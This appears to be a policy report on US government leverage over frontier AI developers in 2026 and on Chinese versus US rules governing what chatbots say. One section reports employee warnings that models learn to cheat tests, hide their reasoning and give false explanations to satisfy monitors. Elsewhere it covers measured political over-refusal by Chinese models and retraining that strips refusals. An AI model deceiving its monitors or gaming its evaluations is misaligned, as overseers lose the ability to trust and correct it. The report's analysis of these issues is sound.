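Between June and December 2026, the US government took or considered steps that could give it more influence over frontier AI. President Trump ordered a system for reviewing new models before release, and in the same week told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. Officials also discussed taking shares in AI companies. In September, six companies signed a safety accord with Trump, and in December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out.

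Depending on which of these steps it takes, the government might be able to use a model, veto its release or changes to it, or only see how it behaves and how its developer controls it.

| Step | Use | Veto | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review order, 2 June | Unclear, because the rules are secret | None in law, some in practice | Up to 30 days before the first release to partners, if the developer agrees |
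| National security directive, 5 June | Yes, through contracts | Over changes to systems that agencies depend on | Testing of those systems |
| Public shareholdings, under discussion | None | Depends on the rights that come with the shares | Depends on the same rights |
| Accord, 29 September | None | None | None by right |
| Deadlines, 3 December | None | None | Companies announce how they will control their models |

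None of the five obliges a developer to hand over a model's weights.

### Review before release

Under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cybersecurity ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because this access comes before even a limited release, officials may see a model long before the public does. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

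On 21 May, Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day window. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called to argue that the delay would help China, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). A government determined to control new models would probably have held out for longer.

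It is unclear whether "access" includes use. The order mentions limits on how officials may use a model but leaves the details to a framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration shares this framework only with participating companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may only test a new model or may also spend the month using it against foreign networks. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, but that reason does not apply to the rules on what the government may do with the model.

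For a few weeks, US officials could veto each customer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though they had no legal power to impose a veto. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form". In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be approving access "customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Officials had approved roughly 20 customers when OpenAI announced the limits. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as objecting that appointees were choosing the customers with "No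 law. No process. No oversight."

Companies had reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models offline. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that industry representatives hesitated even to press the White House for clearer rules, for fear of similar treatment. When officials later reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, Altman said the company had not been obliged to take part, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Companies may also have cooperated because developers benefit when skilled government testers find a flaw before criminals do, and Altman called the review productive.

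In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official explaining that "they're American companies". More testers would normally find more flaws, so the request looks like an attempt to keep a national advantage, although officials may also have worried about leaks. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it was not entirely excluded.

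The Commerce Department's testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reviewers who answer to the president's staff will find it harder to resist pressure from them to pass a favoured company's model or fail a critic's.

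### What the military and intelligence agencies may demand

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The directive of 5 June gives the government much clearer rights to use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and to buy from several suppliers so that they do not depend on one. It also requires them to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. These staff apparently had worse AI than the public, though people usually fear the opposite.

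The veto comes from a clause written about three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that their missions depend on. This covers the government's own systems and gives officials no say over the version the public uses. But agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make AI companies comply with the administration's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, so one agency could keep a supplier that another had dropped.

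The directive also addresses the risk of losing control of AI, at least on paper. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable" and "controllable", meaning that officials can shape, monitor and correct its behaviour. Agencies that followed this rule would reject a powerful model they could not reliably control. But they must also adopt the best models quickly, and officials in a hurry may accept weak evidence that a model is controllable.

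The directive bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the directive's promises on civil liberties "lip service". The ban doesn't cover lawful surveillance, which can include buying Americans' location data, and it gives citizens no right to sue. Part of the policy is in a classified annex. Still, an employee ordered to build a censorship tool could point to a presidential document that forbids it.

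### Public shares in private companies

On the day he signed the directive, Trump told reporters that officials would "look into" having AI companies give the American public an ownership stake. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock, according to Buntz. In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had held no such talks at that point, and that Trump later said "I might" when asked about investing in the two companies.

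Government stakes in AI developers remain an idea, but the US government already owns stakes in many other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and a Cato analyst who says the administration built this portfolio without approval from Congress.

The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board. In U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto certain company decisions. Unlike an ordinary 5% holding, a golden share in OpenAI could let officials block the release of a model.

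The government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. In November the board of Nvidia, in which the government had no stake, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports that Trump "felt very strongly" about Huang's return.

A stake could also make the government a weaker regulator. OpenAI has sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a 5% holding would be worth $70 billion. Officials would know that a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $7 billion. A stake could be risky for companies too. In a LinkedIn post that Buntz quotes, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared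 this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

The accord of 29 September leaves safety to the companies. Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main commitments:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
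- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

The accord does little to put the government in charge of AI. The reports go to the board, and the accord gives officials no right to read them. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

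Officials may learn more through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose name uses the administration's preferred term for AI. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and has called the company a security risk, so Anthropic will be reporting its failures to an official who has already opposed it. The task force told companies it would not tolerate late reports, but its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

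On 3 December the task force met the companies again and set dates, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have the board committee review its compliance.

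The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they are much less help in judging whether an audit is any good. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. The White House has not announced a penalty for a poor audit or a missed date.

### When employees say their own models are unsafe

On 24 November, between the accord and the deadlines, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. It had spoken to more than two dozen people. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their main worries were that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some models have given false explanations designed to satisfy the people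 monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

The sources were anonymous, but neither company disputed the central claim in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

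The danger here is loss of control, whereas in the Mythos case it was that the model would obey attackers. The report is therefore a better test of what a government does when an AI might not obey anyone. Democratic politicians called for oversight, and Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. The administration's main public step since then has been the 3 December meeting. Officials have not publicly demanded the internal models or ordered the companies to stop training them.

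The administration neither captured the models nor shut them down. It left the companies in charge and asked them to hire auditors. Even that may not have been a response to the employees, because the government was already putting the September accord into practice. Nine days is also a short time, and officials who wanted the models for themselves might not say so publicly. But their behaviour fits Trump's position in September, when he cited competition with China in rejecting calls to slow development. The companies have shown more caution. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

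The June order does not deal well with internal models. Its review period runs up to a release, so a model that a company never releases may never be reviewed. Developers can ask the government to assess models still under development, but they don't have to. The directive, however, requires agencies to get the most advanced models without delay. If companies withheld their best models from the public for safety reasons and agencies then got access, the state would be one of the few users of an AI that its makers could not reliably control. The directive's rule about controllable systems should prevent this, as long as officials believe the companies' warnings.

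### Nationalisation at once or by degrees

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. He argued that no start-up could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and that something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal belongs under a military chain of command with democratic checks. He thought the project would probably resemble the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors, with companies joining more or less willingly.

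Some of this has happened. The June directive offers companies help with security and with vetting their staff, and eight of the companies now supply classified networks. But the leading developers still compete with one another, and the accord makes each responsible for its own technology. A government preparing to take over would more likely be combining their research.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the government could take control under existing law. His claim is untested, because the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But the events of June support him in practice, because officials do not need clear legal authority over a model if they can use other laws to impose heavy losses on a company that refuses. This may not work against a company willing to fight in court for months, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's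 designation.

People also disagree about whether the government should own AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman supports nationalisation, and the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes it. Sanders makes a fairness argument for public ownership: companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should benefit from the wealth. Another argument is that public ownership would make AI more accountable, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But a government that owns a developer cannot easily be a neutral regulator, and it gains an interest in holding back competitors. The accountability argument is also weaker if officials keep their decisions secret, as they have with the review framework.

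Altman has proposed a compromise in which the leading AI companies would each give a similar stake to a government-run fund. This would share the profits without giving officials control. It would also suit OpenAI. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a stake of 1, 2 or 5% as possible "political insurance" that would cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up.

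Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, because it usually happens through shareholdings, subsidies, government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, long before anyone seizes a company. That definition is too broad to be very useful, since it would make many farms and aircraft manufacturers partly nationalised, but it draws attention to how these powers combine. The same government could soon be OpenAI's customer, reviewer and shareholder, and officials who cannot get something from the company through one of these roles can ask for it through another.

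Kalash proposes separating the roles. An independent public fund would hold the shares with little or no voting power, while courts and independent regulators would enforce general laws on safety and content. This would do little to prevent the kind of informal pressure Nvidia's board apparently faced.

### How far partial control reaches

Officials briefly controlled who could use GPT-5.6 by choosing its customers. The secret framework and the request to exclude British testers are some evidence that they wanted this kind of control for the government's own advantage, as capture requires. But the government gave up its 90-day window, let companies keep their models and did not take over the internal systems that alarmed their own developers. This partial and temporary control over early access would become capture if officials regularly used the review period for their own operations, or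 kept a model for themselves after testing ended.

None of the five steps calls for a developer to change what its models tell the public. The June review is about cyberattacks, and the accord's examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical threats. One order signed on the same day as the accord does affect what people read. It puts an AI chatbot on America.gov to guide people to federal services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The administration could shape the chatbot's answers as it shapes any government website, but people would know it was the government's chatbot and could use another one.

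To influence the privately run chatbots that most people use, the government would have to make a further demand of their developers. The existing steps would make that demand easier to deliver, because officials and developers now meet under confidentiality rules before a major release, when delay is expensive. These steps also give developers some grounds to refuse. A reviewer who asked for a change to a model's political answers would exceed an order that covers cybersecurity, and a national security agency that developed a biased model would violate the president's own directive. But both documents are presidential policy, which a president can replace without asking Congress.

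## Rules on what models may say: China's regulation and a US purchasing order

China already controls much of what its public sees from AI models, although private companies build most of them. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment that covers political content before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The United States has no such law, but a presidential order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", which gives officials a way to pressure developers.

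### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government bodies issued together. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a list of ideals that the Communist Party promotes. The measures prohibit some material that many other countries also ban, such as terrorist propaganda. They also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. An accurate account of a famine or a corruption scandal could harm that image, so officials can treat true statements as illegal.

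A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If the provider later finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. If users break the law with the service, the provider must act against them, keep records and report them to the authorities. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

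The rules also protect users' privacy, but mainly from companies. A provider must keep what users type confidential and must not "illegally" pass it on, but it can legally report a user to the authorities and is often required to.

The number of registered services has grown quickly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, reports that 238 services completed registration in 2024. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, put the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

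China also began blocking ChatGPT, the best-known foreign alternative, in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI launched it. The Interim Measures later gave the CAC a general power to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so users there had needed workarounds from the start. Because the block came early, few people had time to get used to the service, which probably prevented the kind of backlash that followed the sudden loss of Instagram.

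### How a model passes the test

A national standard gives companies and officials a way to measure compliance. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under violating socialist values and nine under discrimination, and the rest include privacy, copyright and unreliable medical information. The main tests have numerical pass marks:

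| Subject of the test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items checked by hand, and 10% of all data checked by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Ordinary answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
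| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model that refused every political question could pass the second-to-last test but would fail the last one, which allows no more than 15 refusals in a sample of 300 questions that the model should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Developers therefore have to build a model that talks about politics in an acceptable way, which encourages soft censorship.

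The standard also makes censorship quick to update. Companies keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks. They update the keywords at least once a week and the question banks monthly. After a new scandal, a company could therefore block the relevant words within days and retrain the model later.

Providers must also scan what users type, and must announce a rule that they suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or "unhealthy" content. A model that runs entirely on a phone or laptop must still check its output against a keyword library and keep safety logs. The system must be able to upload or export those logs, so running a commercial model offline does not guarantee privacy.

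The 31 risks do not include loss of control. The standard does require developers to check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These checks could help find some secret loyalties. But most of the tests concern what a model says, and a model could pass them all and still be dangerous in other ways.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process, so a company that ignores it may be unable to launch. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, which translated the text, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

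There is evidence of enforcement, however. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited language models, focusing on their answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC also ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its public account of the results in Beijing, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while other companies, including 360, improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

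### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

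When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, they also tended to write less.

Some answers were worse than refusals because they could mislead a user who did not already know the facts. DeepSeek was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models in the comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. Not every error is deliberate, because models also produce false claims when they have little information about a subject. BaiChuan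 and ChatGLM were wrong only about 8% of the time, which is within the range of the American models.

Questions with no obvious political content can also trigger the filters. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu think this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

A later experiment shows more precisely which requests models refuse. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. For example, Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but refused and directed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

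| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

General caution cannot explain this difference, because a cautious model would refuse the same petition whatever country it concerned. But the American models also treated China differently from other countries. The study does not establish why, so some of the Chinese models' extra refusals may have causes other than Chinese regulation.

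The experiment also tested criticism and organisation separately. Earlier research co-written by Roberts had found that censors on Chinese social media often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern. Even a rally in support of the government shows people how to organise, and the models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in its support, compared with 42% of requests that merely criticised it.

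But 42% is a high refusal rate for mere criticism. Liu and colleagues argue that human censors tolerate some complaints because rulers learn from them about corruption and failed policies. A company has different incentives, since the regulator may punish it for a forbidden answer but is less likely to notice when its model refuses to write a complaint. Handing censorship to companies may therefore produce more of it than the government wants and leave the government less informed.

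These results do not show that Chinese models are stricter about every kind of political request. Liu and colleagues separately compared harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests, but randomly relabelling which models were Chinese and which were American produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

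### How far the language matters

Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. A user would therefore avoid fewer refusals by switching to English than by switching to a foreign model.

Counting only outright refusals can make a model look more open in Chinese than it is, because it misses much of the censorship. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, requests about China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. However, the models evaded more in Chinese, where 23% of political answers gave heavily qualified advice or pointed to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

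This pattern also appears outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates for questions in Russian about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The researchers also counted claims of having no information about a person as refusals, so some of these refusals may be accurate.

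### Training or filters

If the censorship comes from training, it is present in every copy of the weights, including copies run outside the company's service, where the company's filters don't apply.

Gaps in the training data partly explain this. Decades of censorship have left little Chinese-language text about some events, so a model trained on that text may lack information about them. State media in the training data can also influence foreign models. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

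But ignorance cannot explain most of the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive of Pan and Xu's questions, though a general lack of skill or data should have affected those answers too. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to sort requests instead of fulfilling them. The three that completed the task recognised 95% of the time that a piece of criticism was not an attempt to organise people, yet they often refused requests for such criticism.

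Some of the censorship happens outside the model. Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the topic and then erased the conversation. Alibaba's Qwen service sometimes returned a failed data inspection error, which Liu and colleagues counted as a refusal. Neither research team could measure how much of the censorship came from such filters and how much from training.

The role of regulation is also uncertain. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's test that predated the Interim Measures, refused much less than the others. This is consistent with the rules having changed how models behave, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came from an academic project. Both studies compare models that differ in many ways, so neither proves that the law caused the difference. The law is still the most likely explanation, given the text of the rules and the CAC's account of its own campaign.

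### Models that watch people

Language models can also help officials monitor what people say. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool scanned Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the example shows that someone expected officials to be interested in such a tool.

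In most of the better-documented cases, companies do the monitoring on the state's behalf. The CAC's campaign pushed them towards software that recognises the meaning of a sentence and not just keywords. Chatbot users also reveal things they would not post in public. Someone might ask how to complain about a local official long before deciding to do it. Chinese providers have to scan such questions and report the user if they find illegal activity. The law does not require them to send every sensitive question to the police, and there is no public count of their reports.

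### Whether open weights undo the censorship

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of some of their models, so the government might not be able to control what these models say for long.

For a determined user this is largely true. The company's filters don't apply when someone runs the model independently, and further training can remove refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained using questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and reasoned about as well as the original. One company could undo much of another's political training at a small fraction of the cost of building a model.

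Removing refusals does not restore missing facts, however. A model that was not trained on facts about a protest will still lack them, and may make up an answer when it can no longer refuse. Perplexity had to supply accurate answers as well as train the model to respond. A model labeled "uncensored" may also still refuse some questions. Of the five American models that Pan and Xu tested, Llama2-uncensored refused most often, though less than 3% of the time.

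Altered models are also unlikely to reach most people in China. Anyone who offered R1 1776 to the public there would be subject to the Interim Measures, and the model would fail the political tests. Individuals could run a copy at home, but the full version needs much more powerful hardware than most people own. Even VPNs, which are much cheaper and easier to use, have few users in China. The Interim Measures exempt companies and universities that use AI without offering it to the public, so an engineer or professor might work with an unrestricted model while most citizens use a censored one.

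Outside China, the effect of these rules depends on whether anyone checks the models. A foreign company may build a product on a Chinese model without thinking about politics, and its customers may not know which model they are using. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Open weights also help censors. OpenAI's investigators believed that the surveillance tool they found ran on Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had published.

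### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed his order on 23 July 2025. The text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives examples of the problem it is meant to solve. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. Agencies may now buy only language models that follow two principles:

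- Truth-seeking: a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

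Under the exception in the second principle, a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company could sell the government an opinionated model if it were open about the opinions. The order also says the government "should be hesitant" to regulate models in the private market.

The White House budget office explained how to apply the principles in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor must provide its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and how well it performs, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also request more, including:

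- system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block;
- the results of tests for political bias, and how the vendor carried them out;
- any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules.

The last item could help expose Chinese censorship, because a vendor of a product built on a Chinese model might have to disclose what the developer changed for the CAC. Under the guidance, agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, and it exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, although officials should still check them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

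A vendor that breaks the principles gets a reasonable time to correct the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. On that view, the rules may do little to change any model.

### From principles to contract terms

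The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the policy into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, published on 6 March, covered much more than bias. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have let the government use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. The Pentagon had just made a similar demand of Anthropic, and the draft would have extended that demand to civilian suppliers.

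The GSA dropped both terms in June after the industry objected, but it made the rules on bias stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would have had to "ensure" that a model complied, whereas the first draft had required only commercial efforts. Officials could have tested models without warning and kept the questions secret until they took action against a vendor. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

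The version issued on 1 October is much milder. Agencies could use it immediately for new contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that the GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to favour accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still request documents about the principles and reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The president's order also remains in force.

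### Protecting neutrality or pressuring speech

The argument for the order is that the government is a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits or summarise research needs accurate answers, and voters of all parties pay for the chatbot. The order cites a real failure involving historical pictures. Requiring developers to disclose hidden instructions would also make it harder for anyone, including a government, to influence answers secretly.

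Critics of the order question who decides what counts as ideology. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its definition of DEI includes ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which researchers study and dispute. A model that summarised this research fairly might satisfy the first principle and appear to break the second. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and might become a reason to reject companies whose models produce answers officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the October clause but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

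Vague rules can influence companies even if officials never enforce them. A developer that does not know what is allowed may avoid the subject altogether, as Chinese companies seem to do with criticism of the government. Possible penalties add to the pressure. The budget office told agencies to treat important requirements as "material" to payment, and Mondaq, writing about the March draft, warned that a vendor could therefore face claims for triple damages if it billed the government while violating those requirements.

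The order could also affect people with no connection to government contracts, because most developers sell much the same model to everyone. The effect depends on how a company complies. Giving federal customers a different system prompt costs very little and leaves the public version unchanged. Retraining is expensive, so a company may prefer to do it once for all its customers. Suppose a separate federal version costs $10 million a year to maintain. A developer that earns $200 million a year from agencies would probably pay for it, but one that earns $5 million would have to give up the contracts or change its model for everyone.

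There is no good public evidence yet that the order has changed the answers ordinary Americans get. Researchers could compare how successive versions of the same models answer questions on the subjects the order names. But any change might not be due to the order, because developers also change their models for commercial reasons, and some may agree with the order anyway.

### Comparing the two systems

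| | China's Interim Measures and standard | The US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on companies, with a recommended standard for testing | Binding on federal agencies, and on companies only through contracts |
| Scope | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Language models that agencies buy, apart from national security systems |
| Proof of compliance | Assessment before launch for influential services, with numerical pass marks | Documents from the vendor, with no fixed pass mark |
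| Remedy | Orders to correct the service, suspension, and criminal penalties for crimes | Time to correct the problem, then loss of the contract and removal costs |
| Position of a developer that refuses | Cannot lawfully serve the Chinese public | Can sell to everyone except federal agencies |

In both systems, officials judge a model by its political answers, and companies have to guess what will satisfy them. But China's system gives the state far more control. A Chinese developer that refuses to comply loses its home market, and its users cannot easily switch to a foreign service. An American developer that refuses loses one large customer, and American users can choose among many chatbots, including Chinese ones. Companies and campaigners also helped get the GSA's terms rewritten twice in seven months.

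American courts would also make it hard to turn the purchasing order into a general rule. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government cannot use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. In 2024 it said that a state may not correct the political balance of private speech on social media. Courts have not settled how far these protections apply to the output of an AI model.

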